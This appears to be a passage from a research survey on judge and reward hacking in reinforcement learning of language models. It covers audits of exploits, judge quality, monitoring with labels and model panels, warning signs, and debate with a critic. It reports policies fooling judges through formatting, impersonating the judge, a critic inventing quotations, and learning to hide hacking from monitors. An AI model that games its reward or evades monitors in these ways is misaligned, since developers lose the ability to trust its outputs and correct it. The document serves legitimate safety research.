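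The timing was predictable because each first exploit in the main runs earned between 234 and 804 rewards before it took hold. An exploit that earns twice as many rewards per step reaches that range in about half the time. In the example run, the stronger policy's exploit was expected to earn only 49 rewards in 1,000 steps. If the same range applied, the policy would have to write the exploit about once in 2,000 answers, instead of once in 10,000, to reach the bottom of the range in that time. This is a rough guide at best, since the range comes from one small model trained at one learning rate.

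### Why the policy hacked only on hard problems

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, none of the 12 runs with planted exploits led to hacking.

The judges accepted 14.7% of exploits on both easy and hard problems. But an accepted exploit earned an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard problems, because the judges that were vulnerable to exploits accepted only 19% to 23% of all early answers to them, compared with 61% to 67% for easy ones. The two sets came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. A developer should still audit hard problems separately, because an average over all problems could hide the danger.

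Adjusting exposure for the size of the advantage also seems to give a better score. An exploit gains from training only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average answer. Li and colleagues derived a similar condition for wrong answers shared across problems. In one run, the exploit with the highest exposure never took hold because the judge accepted it on 30% of problems, only slightly above the 26% acceptance rate for the policy's answers. When Lyu and colleagues adjusted exposure for this difference, the chance of ranking a pair correctly rose from 0.974 to 0.993.

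### What the audit can miss

The most serious limitation is that Lyu and colleagues artificially raised the policy's exploit rates. Planted exploits made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in most of the main runs, and the three control runs without them had no hacking to predict. The experiments therefore show that exposure predicts which available exploit will dominate, but they don't show that an audit would detect one that emerges during training. Policies sometimes find exploits without help. *Checking the Checkers* lists an experiment in which a policy discovered a judge's error and training collapsed in five of ten runs. Most of the wrong answers that judge accepted were empty.

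Sampling can also miss rare exploits. If the policy writes an exploit once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 4,000 has only about a one in three chance of including it. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 answers.

For a fixed text, a developer can avoid this by directly calculating the probability that the policy assigns to it. When Lyu and colleagues used that probability instead of counting samples, their predictions were just as good. But this calculation doesn't help much with exploits that can take countless forms, such as a proof with one hidden mistake.

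The audit also covers only the exploits on the list. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) corrected a policy's training with a list of known hacks and varied how much of the hacking the list covered. When the list covered only a small share at the start, the total probability of hacking stayed high at the end. An exposure audit has the same weakness, so a low score on every listed exploit may just mean that the list is incomplete.

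Even a complete list would predict only the first exploit, because exposure describes the policy at the start of training. In three of the six later runs, a second exploit had replaced the first by step 300. These second exploits had initial exposures of between 0.89 and 1.46 rewarded answers per step, lower than any exploit that took hold in the main runs, so a developer could easily have dismissed them. Once the first exploit fills most of a group of answers, it no longer earns more than the group's average. Training then reinforces only answers that the judge accepts even more often, provided the policy still writes them. The most common exploit therefore tends to take hold first, but the one the judge accepts most often can later replace it.

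Blocking the first exploit doesn't solve this. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that blocked it, and a different exploit took hold in each, only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 in the other.

The developer therefore has to repeat the audit as the policy changes. This takes less work than the first audit because a fixed judge's verdicts on the same texts won't have changed. The training run also supplies the new sample, since eight steps of the example run produce 4,096 answers. Any new wording still has to be tested, though, because a small change to a text can make the judge much more likely to accept it.

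### Auditing the judge without the policy

Arunkumar and colleagues tested their faulty verifiers on explanations of known quality before training. They measured how often a verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher, and whether its scores were too high or too low on average.

Both measurements were necessary. The verifier with random noise and the recall-only verifier ranked the worse explanation higher about equally often (14.3% and 13.2% of the time), but only the recall-only verifier scored too generously on average, and only the policy trained against it learned to pad. Together with a short trial run to see whether every answer soon got the same score, the two measurements predicted what kind of failure each verifier would cause, but they didn't reliably predict how large the damage would be.

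This audit needs explanations whose true quality is known. When Arunkumar and colleagues removed one important rule from a verifier, it decided wrongly in 10.1% of all possible situations, and nobody could have found that error without the complete rules. A developer can meet this requirement by writing some good and bad answers by hand, as long as the bad ones resemble what the policy will eventually produce.

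### Does the capability gap set the pace?

Kenton and colleagues say that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. If the capability gap determines how quickly hacking worsens, a developer should watch how far the policy has moved ahead of the judge. But a weak judge might be easy to fool no matter how strong the policy is, in which case the judge's own quality matters instead.

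*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tried to separate these explanations with 12 pairings of policy and judge on school mathematics. The two policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and initially solved 33% and 61% of the test problems. The eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. They saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer, and the reward depended on how strongly they favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked if the solution was right.

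Wang measured a judge's quality as the chance that it scored a right answer from the policy above a wrong one. The depth of hacking was the share of its original ability to reject wrong answers that the judge had lost by steps 101 to 150. For example, the 3B Qwen judge at first accepted 27% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and later accepted 86%, so it had lost (0.86 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or about 81%, of that ability.

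The policy tended to hack better judges less deeply. The rank correlation between judge quality and hacking depth was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), where −1 would mean that a better judge was always hacked less deeply. The correlation between the gap and hacking depth was only −0.30, and its interval included zero.

Wang planned two comparisons in advance to test whether the gap between judge and policy determined how quickly honest play eroded. If it did, honest play in each comparison should have lasted at least as long in the pairing where the judge had the larger lead. The table gives this lead on a scale that combines the judge's quality with the policy's accuracy.

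| Comparison | Policy | Judge | Judge's lead | Judge's quality | Step when half its ability was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5B | Qwen 3B | 2.40 | 0.844 | 26 |
| First | 1.5B | Qwen 7B | 1.49 | 0.873 | 90 |
| Second | 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 1.76 | 0.740 | 19 |
| Second | 1.5B | Qwen 3B | 0.99 | 0.808 | 37 |

In the first comparison, the policy fooled the judge with the larger lead 3.5 times sooner. The ratio falls to 2.6 if a judge counts as fooled after a loss of 30% instead of half. In the second comparison, the policy also fooled the judge with the larger lead sooner. However, across all 12 pairings, neither quality nor the gap clearly correlated with how soon the policy fooled the judge, and Wang says the data can't formally separate their effects.

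Size was a poor measure of a judge's quality. The larger judge held up better within each family of models, but three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different families lost 37%, 67% and 85% of their ability to reject the smaller policy's wrong answers.

### Why accuracy mattered in one study and not the other

Wang's result seems to contradict that of Lyu and colleagues, who found that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers didn't predict hacking. The results probably differ because Lyu and colleagues' judges could see the correct answer. Those judges could reject almost any ordinary mistake, so the policy had little to exploit except odd texts. Wang's judges had to work out for themselves whether a solution was right, and the policies exploited ordinary mistakes. In a sample of 220 wrong-looking answers that had fooled a judge, 127 had the wrong plan and 54 contained an arithmetic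 slip. One fluent solution was correct except for the final sum, where it gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

Wang's setting is more relevant to oversight, and a list of strange strings would have missed nearly all of this hacking. A developer whose judge has no access to the correct answer needs to test the judge on the policy's own wrong answers as well as on known exploits, which requires a set of problems with reliable labels.

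Wang also screened eight other measurements on the first eight pairings, looking for a better warning sign than the judge's quality. He selected the best one before testing it on three new judges. It put two of the three possible pairs of judges in the right order, while the original measure of quality got all three right. A random guess would order three judges correctly one time in six, so this is weak support for either measure.

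### Why a judge well below its policy is still an open case

Wang's experiments don't include the situation that worries Kenton and colleagues most, in which the judge can't follow the policy's work. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the judge was at least as large as the policy. The exception paired a 0.6B judge with the 1.5B policy, but they were close in ability, since the judge solved 58.5% of the problems itself and the policy solved 61%. Wang compared this judge with one from a different model family that had already lost 96.5% of its ability to reject wrong answers, which left almost no room for the smaller judge to do worse. The policy didn't fool the smaller judge any sooner, but this is little evidence of how a judge would hold up if it couldn't follow the policy's work.

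The experiment by Kenton and colleagues doesn't settle the matter either. They found that weakening the judge further made hacking faster, but this change both lowered the judge's quality and widened the gap.

The two explanations may also be hard to separate, because the same judge can make more mistakes on a stronger policy's answers. Wang paired four judges with both policies. All four were worse at judging the larger 1.5B policy's answers, and they accepted more of its wrong answers even before training against the judge began. The 3B Qwen judge, for example, accepted 27% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and 36% of the larger one's. So a more capable policy can make a fixed judge less accurate, even if only the judge's quality determines how fast hacking develops. This is another reason to repeat the audit on recent answers during training.

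### Earlier evidence on capability and reward hacking

Before language models were common judges, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied the effect of a policy's capability in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained policies on nine flawed rewards in four simulations: road traffic, a response to COVID, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They varied the size of the policy by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. More capable policies often got a higher flawed reward and a lower true one. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the policy's behaviour changed suddenly at a certain size.

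In one of these cases, the policy controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The true goal was to keep journey times short, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller policies learned to merge smoothly. Larger ones stopped their own cars on the slip road, so the cars on the motorway, which outnumbered them, never had to slow down and the average speed rose. The average journey took longer, however, because the passengers in the stopped cars were stuck.

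Sudden changes like this are a problem for any audit of the starting policy, because a smooth trend among weaker policies doesn't predict them. A good match between the flawed reward and the true one didn't reliably prevent hacking either. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation between the two in most of the cases where hacking occurred. But their rewards were fixed formulas, and their policies were trained from scratch in simulators, so the results may not carry over to language-model judges.

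In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which are closer to a modern judge. A reward model is a language model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. They used one large reward model in place of human opinion and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then trained policies against the smaller models. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

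They described the curve in terms of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, the true reward R is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α sets the early gain and β how quickly the gain wears off. According to this formula, the true reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller β and about the same α, so the peak came later and was higher. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7 and the reward there is 1.4. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to d = 4.5 and raises it to 1.8.

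The formula also implies that the true reward returns to its starting value once d reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak, whatever α and β are. Gao and colleagues found that d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If the example run followed this curve and peaked at step 300, continued training would have cancelled all the improvement by about step 815.

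The policy's size mattered much less than the reward model's. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one of 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. The gap between the reward model's score and the true reward was also nearly the same for both policies. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to over-optimise faster. They tested only these two sizes.

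*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern with more recent models. Policies of three sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, were trained on medical questions against a weak verifier. At every size, the share of credit that the verifier gave wrongly began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. A policy trained against a stronger verifier was still improving on a separate medical test at the end of the run.

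These results and those of Pan and colleagues are compatible if capability matters mainly when an exploit takes skill. Only the larger of Pan and colleagues' policies learned to stop cars to raise the average speed, while both of Gao and colleagues' policies could apparently find whatever fooled the reward model. An audit of the starting policy would then be most informative about exploits that need no skill and least informative about those that only a stronger policy can carry out. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of actively manipulating the reward model, which their own policies were not.

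## Detecting judge hacking during training

An audit covers only the exploits on its list, so a developer also has to monitor the training run. Reward rises both when the policy gets better at the task and when it gets better at fooling the judge, so the developer needs an independent measure of correctness to tell these apart. The most reliable one is a small set of problems with known answers that isn't used in training.

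### The same judge at two checkpoints

Suppose the developer of the example run sets aside 500 such problems. The solver answers all of them at step 200 and again at step 800, and the developer compares the judge's verdicts with the correct answers. To keep the arithmetic simple, an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected answer earns 0. The counts are invented.

| | Step 200 | Step 800 |
|---|---|---|
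| Right answers that the judge accepts | 270 | 235 |
| Right answers that the judge rejects | 30 | 15 |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 20 | 150 |
| Wrong answers that the judge rejects | 180 | 100 |
| **Average reward** | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| **Share of answers that are right** | 60% | 50% |
| **False positive rate** | 10% | 60% |
| **False negative rate** | 10% | 6% |

The first four rows form a confusion matrix. The average reward rose by 19 points while the solver's accuracy fell by 10. The judge is the same throughout, so the change is in the solver's wrong answers.

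The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) reduces the four counts to one number. It is 1 when the verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. With TP and FP for the right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN for the wrong and right answers that it rejects,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 48,000 / 60,448, or 0.79, at step 200 and 21,250 / 52,604, or 0.40, at step 800. Kenton and colleagues plot the judge's MCC beside reward and accuracy for their own runs. MCC is more informative than the judge's accuracy when most answers are right. If the solver were right 95% of the time, a judge that accepted everything would be 95% accurate, but its MCC would be 0 by convention.

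The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) can also fall without judge hacking. If the judge kept both error rates at 10% while the solver improved from 60% to 95% correct, the MCC would drop from 0.79 to 0.50, because wrong answers would make up a smaller share of what the judge rejects. A developer who sees the MCC fall should check the false positive rate before concluding that the policy is hacking the judge.

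Counting the two kinds of error separately also keeps them from cancelling out. At step 200 the judge made 50 mistakes, but the average reward of 0.58 was close to the true accuracy of 60% because the 20 wrongly accepted answers offset most of the 30 wrongly rejected ones. Reward can also rise without any hacking. If the judge had accepted all 300 right answers at step 200, the reward would have been 0.64.

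### What a few hundred labels can show

With 500 answers, measured accuracy is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way, so a fall from 60% to 58% would be too small to detect. The false positive rate often moves much further, as it does in the example, and then it gives a clearer warning.

Having the judge read 500 answers eight times each would cost about $4 per checkpoint. Labeling the answers costs more, unless each problem has a short final answer that a program can compare with the new checkpoint's answers. For a research summary or a legal argument, someone has to grade 500 new answers at every checkpoint.

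A few hundred labels may be more useful for measuring judge hacking than as a reward, since a policy trained on them could memorise the answers, leaving the developer with no independent check. Kenton and colleagues, however, argued that a developer who had labels would use them as the reward. But people can most easily label the problems they can solve, and Lyu and colleagues found hacking only on hard ones, so a good result on the labelled set may not carry over to the rest.

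### Comparing the judge with a panel

Where labels are too expensive, a developer can compare the training judge with other judges that don't affect the reward. A team at Scale AI did this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using medical and science questions that each came with a rubric. The comparison judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The team trained one policy in each field against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another against a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

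The team defined an exploitation rate to track hacking. Every 25 steps, it identified the rubric criteria that the training judge now credited but hadn't at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, weighted by each criterion's importance, that all three panel judges reject. If the judge newly credits 40 equally weighted criteria and all three panel judges reject 14 of them, the rate is 35%. This measures what training has just taught the policy and excludes mistakes the judge was already making. Random variation in the judge's verdicts can also produce new credits, so the trend is more informative than the starting level.

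| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, supported the panel's verdict. The policy trained against the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained against the strong judge kept improving well after step 200, reaching 0.319 at step 350 and ending at 0.316.

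Hacking continued under the strong judge, where the whole panel still rejected about one in five new credits. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors as the weak one, but the errors were of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. Both judges gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic.

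The Scale AI team ran each configuration only once and treats the panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth. The unanimity rule makes the exploitation rate conservative because it excludes any credit that even one panel judge would have allowed.

### When the panel makes the same mistakes

The panel's verdict also depended on the rubric. With the rubric, the three panel judges preferred the policy trained against the strong medical judge to the model it started from on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something and little of it penalised errors or padding, so a developer who gave the panel the same rubric as the training judge would have seen only improvement.

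Judges can also share weaknesses that nobody wrote down. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a four-billion-parameter model answer school mathematics problems and then judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou trained the model to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, with step-by-step reasoning switched off to keep its accuracy low. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a smaller sample, the original model, held fixed as the judge, went from accepting 65% of wrong answers to accepting 89%, so the answers had become more convincing.

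Zhou then gave the answers to judges that had played no part in training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (Qwen3-4B) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

These figures imply that the unanimous panel's overall pass rate (last row) rose from about 50% to 57%, which a developer could mistake for modest progress. The training judge's pass rate rose about three times as much, so the widening gap was still a warning. But hacking would still have been possible if both rates had risen together. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that a fairly weak policy could learn to fool stronger judges.

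Zhou also gives a limit on how far the pass rate can exceed accuracy. The gap between them is

gap = (share wrong × false positive rate) − (share right × false negative rate)

At step 800 of the example run, the gap is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.06, or 0.27. The false positive rate can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, and it can be large only when the policy is often wrong. Zhou's policy was wrong 79% of the time before training, and the gap reached 0.74. A small gap can be misleading, because it may only mean that few answers are wrong. When Zhou let the policy reason step by step, it was right 84% of the time and the gap was only 0.09, yet the judge accepted 54% of its wrong answers.

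A judge that can solve the problems itself offers a better check. Zhou's judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer before deciding, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems. On coding problems, a smaller judge whose own solutions were mostly wrong did slightly worse when it had to write down its own answer first. The check is therefore least useful when the policy has outgrown the judge.

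Scores on new questions can still be inflated if the same judge marks the answers. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a sweep of 16 runs in which one policy's score on SimpleQA, a benchmark it had never trained on, jumped from about 5% to 95% after roughly 400 steps. The judge, GPT-4o, could see the reference answers. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, it marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Five repeated gradings gave almost the same score, so the judge's consistency did not show that its grades were accurate.

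The policy had learned to use headings, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context". To test whether this formatting affected the judge, Su had a model reformat the answers from other runs without changing their content, and the answers' scores rose by 7 to 13 points. A developer can run this test without knowing any correct answers. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2026) applies controlled changes like this during training to look for hacking more generally. With language models, about a quarter of the method's alarms were false, and it missed about a fifth of the cases people had identified.

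### Why it is hard to stop at the right time

If a policy peaks at step 200, the developer would like to stop there, but the reward doesn't show when the peak occurs. In all four of the Scale AI team's main runs, the training judge's score was highest at or just before the final checkpoint. Developers also can't recognise a peak until the policy has passed it, so they have to save checkpoints and go back to the best one. Even with labels, the decline may be too small to detect. The drop on HealthBench between steps 200 and 450 was 1.5 points out of 100, well within the uncertainty of a 500-problem test.

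Stopping training runs that hack the judge works well if a trustworthy outside score exists. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated a computing platform that ends training jobs based on their scores on separate evaluations. The platform caught 99% of the runs that were hacking, and 98% of the runs it stopped were hacking. But the simulator supplied scores that tracked true quality with some added noise, and obtaining such scores is the main difficulty in practice.

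The Scale AI team proposes a stopping signal called the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside judge. The team shows the policy the rubric, collects ten answers to each question, and compares how likely the policy is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two likelihoods get closer as the policy learns what the rubric asks for. When they stop converging, the policy has probably stopped improving. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the signal peaked at the same step as the panel's score for the two smaller policies and 75 steps earlier for the largest. The signal can't detect a fault in the rubric, because it treats answers written with the rubric as the target.

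The peak in quality is easier to find when the answers haven't been trained to please a judge. *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025) had a model repeatedly revise advice for rice farmers and had experts rate each round. The round that several model judges scored highest on average was always within one round of the experts' favourite. Individual judges came that close in between 12.5% and 87.5% of cases. The worst was the model that had written the advice, which is a reason not to let a policy choose its own stopping point.

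Even a perfectly timed stop leaves some hacking. The weak medical judge's exploitation rate was already 39% at the first measurement. Stopping also limits the policy to what it can learn from the weak judge, and on HealthBench that policy performed worse than the one trained with the strong judge.

### Signs that come before the hacking

In 2026, several groups looked for warning signs of judge hacking that appear before accuracy starts to fall, mostly in experiments where they already knew what the exploit would be.

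Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to the judge's score for features such as self-praise or particular words. They counted hacking as having started once the bonus was visibly inflating the reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. In the six runs where hacking occurred, it started between steps 68 and 478. The first 60 steps gave some indication of the timing. Features that were more common in good answers than in bad ones during those steps took hold by step 116, while those much more common in bad answers took more than 450 steps.

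The team also built an agent that reads the training logs without seeing the bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a theory of what has changed, then searches for when the change began. The best version found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting point were off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six. Because every run contained hacking, the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also needs late answers to recognise a change, so it is better at diagnosis than at early warning.

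Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models to write programs that had to pass a flawed set of tests, and questioned the models at each checkpoint. They showed the model programs that passed without solving the task, and asked whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The share of programs for which the model answered all three questions correctly rose above 35% about 40 training steps before sustained hacking began. Models that scored high on these questions at a checkpoint but hacked less than 5% of the time were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later. The 35% threshold comes from these runs and hasn't yet been tested as an alarm level.

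The same experiment shows why a drop in hacking can be misleading. After hacking began, Beigi and colleagues switched to correct tests, and the hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the model's answers to their questions barely changed. When they restored the flawed tests, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate how often a model uses exploits that are too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. It started the model's reasoning with text that leads towards an exploit, counted how often the model followed through, and adjusted for how unlikely the model was to write that opening itself. The early estimates were too low by a factor of 100 to 100,000, because most early exploits came from innocent-looking reasoning. The trend in the estimates still correctly separated the exploits that later became common from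 those that didn't. However, EleutherAI used supervised training instead of reinforcement learning, and mostly had to distinguish a model trained on exploits from models that weren't.

Identical runs can also start hacking at different times or not at all, so one clean run is weak evidence that the next will be clean. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded when hacks reached at least half of a policy's answers in 325 runs on coding problems with known loopholes. Policies that hacked more often at the start didn't always reach that point sooner. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem also affected the timing. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model predicted the typical starting point with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% from five real runs of the same set-up. When Zhou repeated the self-judging experiment with a Gemma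 model, three of five runs led to hacking.

All these signals become less reliable if they affect the reward. Deng and colleagues warn that adding a hack detector to the reward can teach a policy to hide its hacking, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same conflict between policy and monitor. Some researchers look for signals that are harder to disguise, such as the model's internal activity while it writes. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) used this activity to detect hacking even when the visible text looked harmless. A developer who keeps the monitor out of the reward can still use it to decide when to pause the run.

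## Keeping the judge fixed and adding a critic

Pausing a run stops the hacking but leaves the developer with the same judge. One way to continue is to keep that judge and add a critic, as in the debates between Alice and Bob. The critic is usually the same model as the solver, so it can use any ability the solver gains in training, and the judge should get better help as the policy improves. Kenton and colleagues think this approach is more likely to keep working on very capable models than updating the judge or limiting how far the policy can move.

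However, the critic's reward also comes from the judge, so training could teach the critic either to find the solver's mistakes or to exploit the judge's.

### A debate turn by turn

The experiments of Kenton and colleagues used this sequence:

1. Alice, the solver, reads a mathematics problem, reasons in private and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob, the critic, reads the problem and the solution. He also reasons in private, then writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
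3. In the longer version, Alice writes a rebuttal under a word limit.
4. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and votes eight times on whether Alice's original answer is correct.
5. Alice's reward, r, is the share of votes in her favour. Bob's reward is 1 − r.

Alice's rebuttal earns the same reward as her solution. A critique or rebuttal over the word limit loses reward in proportion to the excess.

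For each problem, the algorithm picks one turn at random to train, plays the debate once up to that point, and then has the policy write several versions of that turn. Each version leads to its own verdict, and the algorithm compares the rewards. With two turns, about half of each batch trains Alice and half trains Bob.

### Accuracy with and without a critic

The policy was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the fixed judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. Kenton and colleagues did three runs without a critic, which differed only in their random seed, and four with a critic, one for each word limit and one with different instructions for Bob. In a final run, they rewarded the policy for matching the true answers, to estimate how well it could do with a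 perfect judge.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using the judge instead of the true answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

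The difference after the peak matters more than these two percentage points. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. With one, accuracy stayed level from about 40% of the way through training, and the judge's verdicts kept matching the truth about as well as before for much longer. A developer without labels can't tell when to stop training, so a policy that stays near its peak accuracy is more useful.

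With nobody arguing against it, the solver learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or Bob, who wasn't playing. The transcripts show such comments in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile one at a time during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch if letter 8 has already been typed. Alice assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch, and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. Alice also wrote in her solution that Bob couldn't find any flaws, and added "Easy win." The judge repeated her reasoning and accepted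 the answer. In a run with a critic, Alice made a similar mistake while finding the minimum of an expression. Bob explained the mistake in under 100 words, and the judge rejected her answer.

Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that training with a critic gives the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high. Their calculation treats several answers to one problem as independent evidence, although a policy that solves an easy problem once will usually solve it again. The comparison also uses only seven runs.

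The solver also trained more slowly in the run with a critic, which makes the result harder to interpret. To keep training stable with two players, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the solver. These changes could have delayed hacking even if the critic did nothing. But peak accuracy was higher with the critic, and when they matched solvers and critics from neighbouring checkpoints, both players seemed to have stopped improving well before the end of training. These findings suggest that slower training doesn't fully explain the result. A run without a critic at the same low learning rate would test this more directly.

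Two simpler changes to the baseline made things worse. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the policy hacked the judge faster. When Alice had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. The policy hacked this judge faster. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and adding a rebuttal as well slowed it further. With both, solver accuracy was nearly the same as with the normal judge and a critic alone. In preliminary experiments with the normal judge, the rebuttal made no difference, presumably because the critic was already enough.

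More debate can make up for some of a judge's weakness, but the debates were poor. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. When Alice could reply, she used bold type and capital letters to accuse Bob of misconduct. However, the judge seemed to focus more on the mathematics when it had read both sides.

### When the critic hacks the judge

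A critic can hack the judge by exploiting its false negatives, just as a solver can exploit its false positives. In the preliminary experiments where accuracy collapsed, the critic, Bob, had no word limit. His critiques grew longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debate training will usually end in judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

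Telling the critic to be honest didn't help. In most runs, Bob's instructions described him as an "Honest Broker" who should confirm a correct solution. He often did so early in training but rarely later. By the end, he behaved the same way as a critic told to attack, because both earned reward only when Alice lost votes.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment in which the critic's hacking got steadily worse. That experiment used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as the policy, a weaker 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, and problems from an older, easier mathematics benchmark. In the longest version of the game, which had four turns, the critic took the second and the last. It learned to call every solution inadequate in strong, emotional language. Sometimes it agreed with the solver in its first critique, then declared the solution incorrect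 in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

After the first 50 steps, the weaker judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, also did so, but the change was slower. Yet the solver's accuracy kept rising, and with the weaker judge it ended above that of a solver trained without a critic. The evidence is thin because the published curves come from a single random seed, and the researchers had put more effort into the debate instructions than the baseline instructions. The policy could also already solve most of the problems, which Kenton and colleagues suspect is why the experiment limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words).

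Training depends on differences in reward, so a solver can keep improving under a judge that rejects most of its good work. Suppose the judge at first accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, but accepts only 20% and 5% after the critic learns to attack every answer. Training still favours right answers because they still earn more than wrong ones, but the solver learns from fewer problems. If it writes eight answers to each problem, half of them right, and the judge votes once on each answer, the judge will reject all eight on about a third of the problems, and the solver will learn nothing from those. If the critic wins whatever the solver writes, right and wrong answers earn the same reward. This may have happened in the runs that collapsed.

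The critic also has the advantage of speaking last. Giving the solver a rebuttal removes this advantage, but it also gives the solver another chance to persuade the judge instead of explaining. The players could instead write their final statements at the same time, or the critic could lose reward when the solver shows that a criticism is false. There is not yet solid evidence for either change.

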